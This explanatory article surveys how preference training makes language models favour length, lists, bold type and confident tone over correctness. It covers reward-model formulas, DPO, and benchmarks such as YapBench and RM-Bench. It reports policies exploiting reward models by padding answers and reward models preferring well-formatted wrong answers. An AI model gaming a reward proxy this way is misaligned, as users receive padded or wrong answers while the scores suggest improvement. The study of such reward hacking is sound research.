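# Why stylistic shortcuts transfer across tasks, domains and languages more readily than content quality

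## What is a stylistic shortcut, and how does preference training create one?

A stylistic shortcut is a feature of presentation that a language model relies on because it was associated with approval in training, even though it does not make answers better. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This does a lot to make models helpful, but afterwards they also tend to write longer answers with more lists and bold type, and some of that change is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

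### From comparisons to a score

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers collect these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore treats preference data as a proxy for what developers want.

The best-known recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this data in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. It is usually a language model with one extra layer on the end that produces the number. To connect the numbers with the labels, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

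P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the training loss on this pair is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Either way, the training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

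The formula doesn't include the reason A won. Suppose the winning answers in a dataset are correct more often than losing ones, and also contain lists more often. Adding a little to the score of every answer with a list will then raise the winner's score relative to the loser's more often than it lowers it, so the loss will fall.

In the second step, the policy (the language model that writes the answers) responds to many prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty for diverging from the starting model, because the policy can otherwise learn to produce strange text that scores well.

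Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train the policy on the comparisons themselves, with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. The algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the best policy for a given reward is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to one prompt meet. So the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

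P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

with π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B has an implied preference for A of only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing. A policy under DPO therefore has a reward model inside it, in effect, and the comparisons can teach it the same wrong lessons.

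### Where style ends and content begins

A style feature is a property of how an answer is presented, such as its length, lists, bold text, tone or stock phrases. Most are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. Content quality is whether an answer is correct, relevant and sufficient for its prompt. It can't be measured by counts like these, because judging it requires knowing the question and often the right answer.

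The usual way to tell a stylistic shortcut from a real improvement is to change an answer's style, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the answer got better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this test by defining a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features under study, the expected true reward does not depend on it.

Length is harder to classify as a shortcut than exclamation marks are, because it sometimes comes from useful content. In algebra, an eight-line worked solution helps a student more than "x = 4" because it shows the steps. Padding "x = 4" to eight lines with pleasantries doesn't help the student at all. A test for a length shortcut should therefore compare the short answer with a padded version, since shortening the worked solution would remove content along with length. A reward model should give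 credit for the steps, but it has a shortcut if it gives the same credit for padding.

Whether rewarding a list is a shortcut depends on the prompt. A numbered list and a single paragraph can contain the same eight steps for changing a tyre, but the list is better because someone kneeling by the road can find their place in it. The format itself helps the reader, so by the definition above the list is not spurious for this prompt. A numbered list has no such benefit in an answer to "Was my friend right to be angry?", and a model that still rates the answer higher for being a list is using a shortcut.

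Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about length in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. In their view, a request like "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer, while a question about what gives garlic its spice calls for a direct one. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long-form answers to questions. The standard reward model chose wrongly on 64% of the pairs they classed as length-neutral and 19% of the length-sensitive ones. Balancing the training data by length lowered the first error rate to 37% but raised the second to 44%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. A version that adjusts the weight given to length according to the prompt reached 63% accuracy. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, which builds some of the difference between the two error rates into the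 test. But the fall in overall accuracy doesn't depend on the sorting, and it suggests that some of what the standard model had learned about length was right.

People also disagree about what good presentation is. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets and found that, in one of them, annotators disagreed more about paragraphs versus bulleted lists than about any other feature. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs, so the average label goes against their preference.

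Preference data alone is not enough to identify which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity. If winning answers are both longer and more thorough, a reward for length and a reward for thoroughness can fit the labels about equally well. Telling them apart requires comparisons in which the longer answer is not the more thorough one.

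### Why style goes along with approval

Part of the correlation comes from annotators who like certain kinds of presentation. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-point higher win rate, after controlling for length. They can't say whether the formatting caused the votes, but they note that a model could learn it even if it didn't.

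AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in several datasets. In the data judged by humans, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. In a collection judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. The sizes of these gaps are not strictly comparable, because the two collections contain different prompts and answers. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and hyperlinks, which the human voters did not.

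The direction of the correlation can change with the dataset. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict labels and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one subset, length and formatting mostly marked the rejected answers. In another, which the benchmark's designers had built to be neutral, length still doubled the odds of a particular label. In a third, the search found no predictive features among 95 candidates. A reward model's style preferences therefore reflect the particular comparisons it was trained on.

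Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what training does with such a correlation. They study DPO in a simplified setting where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features and the gaps between scores stay small. Take just one quality feature and one style feature. Let c be the preferred answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and s the same difference in style. The first training step moves the weight on style in proportion to E[s], the average style difference. If winners have more lists than losers on average, for whatever reason, the weight on lists starts to rise at once. By the end of training, and starting from zero, the weight on style has settled at a value proportional to

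E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c]

which is zero only by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that E[c] is 0.5, E[s] is 0.3, E[cs] is 0.2 and both mean squares are 1. Style then gets a little under half the weight of quality, although in this setting only quality makes an answer better. The second term means that trouble can arise even when winners and losers are equally stylish on average. If style and quality differences vary together, the fit puts some (negative) weight on style anyway.

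More data from the same source does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong weight. Moya and colleagues suggest adding pairs that are equal in quality but different in style, with the winner picked at random, so that relying on style no longer helps predict the winner. They leave open how to find or build such pairs at scale.

### A mild tilt in the data, a strong preference in the model

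*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more reward models favor certain features than people do. It used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by turning prose into a list, and then rewrote the result to undo the change. The study compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions. For each feature, four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges chose between the versions for 100 queries, and three people voted on each pair.

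The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with human choices, so the models tended to favour features that people, on the whole, slightly disliked.

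The 89.5% figure is the easiest to misread, because people mostly liked the lists too. Reward models and people agreed more on list structure than on any other feature. The large disagreements, above 50%, were over jargon and vagueness. Vagueness is arguably a failure of content, since a vague answer leaves out what the user asked for, so the average correlations cover more than style.

In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with list structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. A reward model that could detect only lists would fit those labels by giving lists a bonus of about 0.64, because sigmoid(0.64) is 0.655. If two answers differed only in the list, that model would always score the one with the list higher, and it would do the same with a bonus of 0.01. Counterfactual tests of this kind record which answer scores higher but not by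 how much, so a mild preference in the labels can become a near-total preference in the test results without any exaggeration in the scores. In policy training, the consistency of the bonus may matter more than its size, because the policy can gain even a small bonus on every prompt.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues had already shown policies doing this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes as labels (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Both reward and answer length increased; on WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To separate the two effects, they grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had improved within each bin. They also ran PPO with a simple formula in place of the learned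 reward model, rewarding answers for being close to a longer target length.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

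On WebGPT, almost the whole gain in reward came from writing more, although longer answers had won only slightly more than half of the comparisons. The win rates come from language models simulating human annotators, and those judges may well favour length. But such a bias can't fully explain the win rates, because taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT than the length-only training did, and these won only 48% of the time. Training for length evidently changed something else in the answers, and Singhal and colleagues guess that the penalty for straying from the starting model pushed the policy towards being more descriptive.

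On most training pairs, the reward model's confidence in its ranking stayed near zero, which means it had learned very little from them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, the longer answer had won, and in most of its confident mistakes, the shorter one had. The model seems to have learned much of its ranking from a small set of easy examples, which fits with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict better. Removing the length imbalance reduced the correlation between length and reward to about zero on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

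These were small models by today's standards, but penalising length can still fail to solve the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a length penalty to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a more recent reward model, its answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty had apparently shifted the optimisation towards another feature that the reward model scored highly.

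It takes very little data to create a preference like this. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed every example containing the format they were testing, either bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest was nearly indifferent to lists, choosing the version with a list in 51% of otherwise matching pairs. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. An extra 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs, raised the figure to 77.5%, and an extra 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. For bold type, an extra 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

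The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the pairs gave an unusually clear training signal. In ordinary preference data, answers with and without a list also differ in many other ways, so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have less effect. The filtered data also contained no examples of the format, good or bad, that could counteract the added pairs. Policy training then amplified the preference further. Models used more lists and bold type after DPO than before, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training, such as PPO, increased this formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

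### The puzzle

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives later, for example in task, subject or language. Transfer is the appearance of a learned preference or habit on inputs unlike the training ones. Moya and colleagues tested one sort of shift with a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, irrelevant features such as lobby size also correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time under the training conditions, 74% when the irrelevant features no longer predicted quality, and 64% when they predicted lower quality.

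But the prompts in that experiment were still about hotels, and the mathematics assumes transfer because it gives the style feature the same weight on every prompt. A large neural network could in principle learn to favour lists in answers to how-to questions without favouring them elsewhere, since comparisons of how-to answers don't show whether a list improves a proof, a program or an answer in Korean. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how policies trained with its method would behave outside their training distribution. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes mathematics and code, many reward models do hardly better than chance when style favours the wrong answer. Why does a shortcut learned on one mix of prompts appear on others?

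## Do models answer at length when a short answer is wanted?

Most finished chat models answer at length when a short answer is wanted, though the excess varies widely between models, and a model whose answers are brief on one kind of question can be wordy on another. This could be because a preference for length has spread from chat to other tasks, but several other factors also make answers longer.

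*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a short answer. Sixty are empty or ambiguous, such as a row of dots or the word "help", and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For each prompt, the team wrote a baseline, the shortest answer they judged correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds the baseline.

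The shortest sufficient answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", which has 8 characters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37, which is 29 more than the shortest answer, so it scores 29. If the model adds "Many people assume it is Sydney, which is the country's largest city.", the answer grows to 107 characters and the score to 99. Few people would object to the first sentence, so a score of 30 or so means little on a question like this. The score excludes the symbols that produce bold type and headings, and any separate reasoning before the answer.

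The benchmark takes a model's median score in each of three categories and averages them. The table gives the results, in extra characters, for some of the 76 entries. A few models appear twice in the full list, with reasoning on and off, and for those the table shows the result with reasoning off.

| Model | Empty or ambiguous | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
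| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 | 1427 |
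| Median of all 76 entries | 190 | 127 | 461.3 | 274.2 |

Models added the most unneeded text when answering the coding requests, typically around 80 words beyond a one-line answer. One prompt asked for the Git command that shows a project's state, which is "git status". Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the command under a heading and added a list of what it shows, a sample of its output and several variants. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and a retired baseball number.

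Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly added that Pluto, with a diameter of 2,377 km, is larger. Borisov and colleagues didn't grade answers for correctness, so their results can't show how often this happens.

### How newer models compare

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, has the best score. Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

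Results differed widely between models from the same developer. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had the worst score of all, while its successor, GLM-4.7, had the fourth best. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote over three times as much surplus text as Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation, mostly because of the coding requests. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, OpenAI's models almost stopped padding one-line code, but their replies to empty or ambiguous prompts grew longer. The three categories did not change together, which suggests that length is not one general habit. The published table dates from the end of 2025, so it leaves out today's leading models.

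### Needless calculations and extra claims

Models can also do work nobody asked for. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, built a dataset called GSM8K-Zero from school word problems. They kept the facts of each problem but replaced its question with one that the text already answers. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70B added up all the slices and answered 48.

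The dataset has 2,978 questions, and Chiang and Lee estimate that 85% of them are sound. The Llama 2 chat models did some calculation in 80% to 89% of their answers, Claude 2 in 75%, ChatGPT in 47% and GPT-4 in 12%. ChatGPT was right 97% of the time when it didn't calculate and 61% when it did.

A model that misreads the question may both calculate and answer wrongly, so this gap doesn't prove that calculating caused the wrong answers. But Chiang and Lee also told the models that they could skip the working if the question was simple. The smallest Llama 2 model then calculated in 33% of its answers instead of 89%, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 68%. Claude 2 also calculated much less, with no change in accuracy. The models could often answer directly, but by default they treated anything that looked like a mathematics problem as one that needed working out. ChatGPT then ran on a version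 of GPT-3.5, the family that later came first on YapBench. This is another sign that length depends heavily on the kind of question.

Surplus is harder to define when a question needs a paragraph-long answer. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers based on the UK government's website. They counted the separate claims in each model's answer and subtracted the number in the reference answer. All 11 models made more claims than the reference, from 5.4 extra for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 made 14.2 extra claims and the older GPT-4o made 8.5, although GPT-5.2 is the more concise of the two on YapBench.

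Majithia and colleagues then added three sample answers to the prompt to show the style they wanted. With these examples, six of the models made fewer surplus claims and five made more. For five of the six that made fewer, the answers also matched the government's information less closely. Some of the omitted claims were therefore correct and relevant, so the count of surplus claims overstates how much of an answer is padding.

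### Comments in generated code

Comments are notes in code that programmers write for human readers and the computer ignores. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the output of 88 models consists of comments when they solve competitive programming problems. For 45.5% of the models, comments made up more than a fifth of the tokens. Two models at opposite extremes had almost the same success rate, about 81%. Comments made up 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's tokens and 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

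Gemini's comments may still have been useful, because comments can help the model that writes them. A language model produces code one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a comment that describes the right method can guide the lines below it. Pan and colleagues tested this by starting a weaker model's answer with comments from a stronger one. When the stronger model had solved the problem, its comments raised the weaker model's success rate by 17 percentage points on average. This benefit depended on the comments' content, since changing one key step to a wrong one, with the length and tone unchanged, removed the benefit. Comments from a different problem lowered the success rate by 21 points. The weaker models also benefited little from instructions to write such comments themselves, so many of the comments models write in practice may well be surplus.

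Unnecessary code also builds up as a program grows. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a test called SlopCodeBench in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Asking for good code at the outset improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. The review suggests two possible causes, length bias in preference training and a quirk of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but researchers had not directly studied how either affects code quality.

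### Other reasons for long answers

Surplus text has at least four possible causes besides preference training. The model may be unsure of the answer. The demonstrations it imitated before preference training may have been long. Training to reason step by step may have lengthened the answers users see. Or its developer may want full answers. YapBench alone can't separate these causes, because it compares finished models that may differ in all of them.

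Some direct evidence supports uncertainty as a cause of long answers. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted answers of more than three tokens as verbose, and called the behaviour verbosity compensation because it resembles how people hesitate and talk around a question when unsure. GPT-4o gave verbose answers to 29% of the questions on average, and to 50% in the worst of the five datasets. Because the instruction was explicit, a misunderstanding about how much the user wanted to read is unlikely to explain these results.

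The verbose answers were also worse. On average they contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording than the concise ones, even though they had more room for it. Statistical measures of the models' uncertainty rose with length too. Zhang, Das and Zhang looked at the first word of some answers to see why. One informative word was much more probable than the rest when the model was confident, but when it was uncertain, the probability was spread over many words. The model then often picked a safe word, such as one from the question, and had to keep going because an answer can't stop there.

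These results are correlations, and a hard question could make a model both wordy and wrong without one causing the other. Uncertainty also doesn't explain long answers to easy questions well. Almost any recent chat model can name the largest planet, yet many add a paragraph about it. In GSM8K-Zero the answer is in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the calculations. Pan and colleagues found that most models comment about as much on programming problems they solve as on those they fail, which would be surprising if uncertainty caused the comments.

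Long demonstrations can make a model wordy before preference training begins. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long reasoning examples to a chat model's demonstrations improved its results on science and mathematics, but also made it reflect excessively, talk to itself and backtrack in ordinary conversation. This is good evidence because the developers changed the demonstrations and saw the answers change. *DeReason* (2026) describes a model that learned to give long answers from demonstrations, then became more concise under reinforcement learning, with its best answers shrinking from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. Chiang and Lee also suspect demonstrations, since developers commonly teach models to show their working on mathematics problems.

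Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers without preference data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model's answers grew longer under a reward that depended only on correctness and format. Some of this growth is useful, because working through a problem takes space, but some comes from a quirk in the training formula. GRPO, a popular method, compares the reward for each of several answers to the same problem with the group's average, then divides the resulting credit or penalty by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less. As expected, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a small Qwen model's wrong answers grew longer during training while its correct ones stayed about the same length.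 *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, changes the formula to avoid this bias.

Those experiments measured everything the model wrote, including its working, whereas YapBench leaves out reasoning that is separate from the answer. A model can reason at length and still answer briefly. When the YapBench prompt was just "1", Olmo 3.1 Think reasoned for several hundred words and then replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the seventh-best score overall. YapBench also includes 14 pairs of entries for the same model with reasoning on and off, and in nine of them the scores differ by less than ten characters. Among the other five, reasoning halved DeepSeek V3.2's surplus and tripled Qwen-Plus's. So reasoning before answering doesn't generally make the answer longer. The comparison can't rule out a lasting effect from training models to reason, because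 both entries in each pair use the same trained model. In some pairs, the reasoning switch may also have done nothing.

Borisov and colleagues sent their prompts without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation. Such instructions therefore can't explain most of the surplus length, although developers' choices during training still could. Those choices can also favour brevity. The Olmo 3 team wanted a chat model that answers everyday questions quickly, and promoted concise answers in its preference training.

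### The same model before and after preference training

The most informative comparison is between one model's answers before and after preference training, because the demonstrations and the underlying model stay fixed. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model with PPO, its answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applied 12 preference-training methods to the same starting model, and ten of them shortened its answers on ArenaHard, a set of demanding user requests. The other two lengthened them. The starting model averaged 1,254 tokens per answer, and the trained models averaged between 516 and 1,588.

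Some of those methods correct for length by design, but ordinary DPO does not, and it still cut the average to 921 tokens. During the same training, the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. When the experiment began with a different model, whose answers were already shorter at an average of 580 tokens, ten methods again shortened them and two lengthened them. The effect of preference training on length evidently depends on the comparisons in the training data, the method, and the length of the model's answers at the start.

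The fact that a model has been through preference training isn't strong evidence that chat preferences caused its long answers, since GPT-3.5 Turbo went through it too and has the best score on YapBench. The before-and-after results don't rule out preference training as a cause either, because requests on ArenaHard often deserve a long answer, and a model could become more concise there while still writing a paragraph when asked for the capital of Australia. A direct test would run YapBench on the same model just before and just after preference training on chat data, which none of these studies did.

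## Do reward models put style before correctness in mathematics and code?

Many reward models put style before correctness, even in mathematics and code. When a wrong answer is longer and better formatted than a correct one, reward models trained in the ordinary way usually score the wrong answer higher. A few models trained on very large, carefully checked datasets mostly avoid this error. Testing reward models directly also avoids a problem with testing finished chat models, whose long answers can come from several stages of training.

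### How RM-Bench works

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately. It includes 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, along with chat and safety prompts. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each problem, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect. They checked correctness automatically, by comparing final answers with the known solution in mathematics and by running tests on the code. Because one model wrote both answers, a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

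GPT-4o's answers were long and had headings, lists and bold type. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting from each answer and then summarise the unformatted version. This gives three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In mathematics they average about 320, 500 and 720 tokens, and within each style the correct and incorrect answers are almost equally long. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons.

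| | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, long | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

One problem is to find where the function tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. Arccos accepts only inputs from −1 to 1, so x must lie between −1 and 1. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x is 0, so the correct answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The incorrect answer correctly gives arccos(1) as 0 and arccos(0) as π/2, but then rules out x² = 1 instead of x² = 0.

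In an easy comparison, the correct solution has a heading for each step and the wrong one is short and plain. In a normal comparison, both have headings or neither does. In a hard comparison, only the wrong solution has headings. The mathematics is the same each time, so a reward model that detected the mistake would get all nine comparisons right. A model that scored only style would get every easy comparison right, about half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones.

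The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore reflects how often style changes which answer the model prefers, while normal accuracy measures how well the model identifies the correct answer when style favours neither. A low hard score can come from a strong style preference or a weak grasp of correctness, because when right and wrong answers score almost the same, even a small bonus for style determines which scores higher. For example, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition". Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

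### The 2024 results by domain

The leading model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, and 13 of the top 20 models scored below that on the hard comparisons. Skywork's hard score includes safety prompts, where it did very well because a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. In the other three domains, its hard accuracy averaged 31%.

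The table compares its results in those domains with those of a much more recent model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 comparisons, at first without correcting for style.

| Model and domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 leader, chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| 2024 leader, mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
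| 2024 leader, code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |

Reward models had their lowest average scores in mathematics and code in 2024, but style doesn't have a much stronger effect there. The top-scoring model that year was 61 points more accurate on easy comparisons than on hard ones in chat, and 59 points more accurate in mathematics. It was worse at recognising correct answers in mathematics and code, where its normal accuracy was 66% and 57%, compared with 80% in chat.

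In code the gap is smaller, at about 45 points for both models. This may be because the rewriting changed the code answers less. Correct code answers average 503 tokens when short and 664 when formatted, compared with 40 and 423 in chat. The errors in code may also have a different cause. A correction for style raised the Gemma model's hard accuracy by 36 points in chat and 14 in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in code.

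Scoring correctness separately from length didn't solve the problem either. Nemotron-340B, a much larger reward model, gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness scores separated right from wrong answers on safety prompts, but in mathematics and code the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

### How far the gap has closed

The best reward models have nearly closed the gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of models trained on 26 million comparisons. People labeled part of the data using search engines and tools that ran code, and language models labeled much of the rest, with the human labels as examples. But ordinary training still produces a large gap. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found one when they trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset.

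| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 leader | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 36 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 22 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 11 |
| The same, with more data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45 |
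| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 41 |

Qwen3-8B's hard accuracy was 49.8% after training on HelpSteer3 and 70.1% after training on the Skywork data. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the training comparisons and how developers use them, though the underlying model matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B scored even higher with the Skywork data. Progress since then has been slow. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the 2025 Llama model averaged 92.8% across all of RM-Bench, slightly ahead of the new 27-billion-parameter system at 91.5%.

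The Skywork results don't include a breakdown by domain. The two ordinarily trained Qwen3 models averaged 67% and 70% accuracy in mathematics and 63% and 61% in code across the three difficulty levels. The 2024 leader averaged 61% in mathematics and 54% in code, so newer models are somewhat better at these subjects even without a correction for style.

Reasoning before judging also helps. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that can give a verdict at once or think first. It averaged 80.3% on RM-Bench when it answered at once and 88.2% when it reasoned first. In a direct comparison of the two modes, reasoning corrected 12% of the verdicts and changed 4% from right to wrong. The model therefore makes some errors because it hasn't worked through the answer, although it could. These figures combine all domains and difficulty levels, so they don't show how much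 of the gain came from resisting style.

A reward model that is biased against long or heavily formatted answers can still score well on hard comparisons, because the longer or more formatted answer in them is always the wrong one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias with school mathematics problems. They took an incorrect answer and a correct one of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words, then padded the correct one to an average of 477. An older reward model did no better than chance before the padding but usually picked the correct answer after it. Several newer models did worse after the padding, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to the padded correct one. A small language model wrote the padding, so clumsy writing or new mistakes may explain part of the drop.

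Tone affected the scores too. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of uncertainty before correct answers to mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a note of doubt. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so a model with a near-perfect score could still use confidence as a shortcut.

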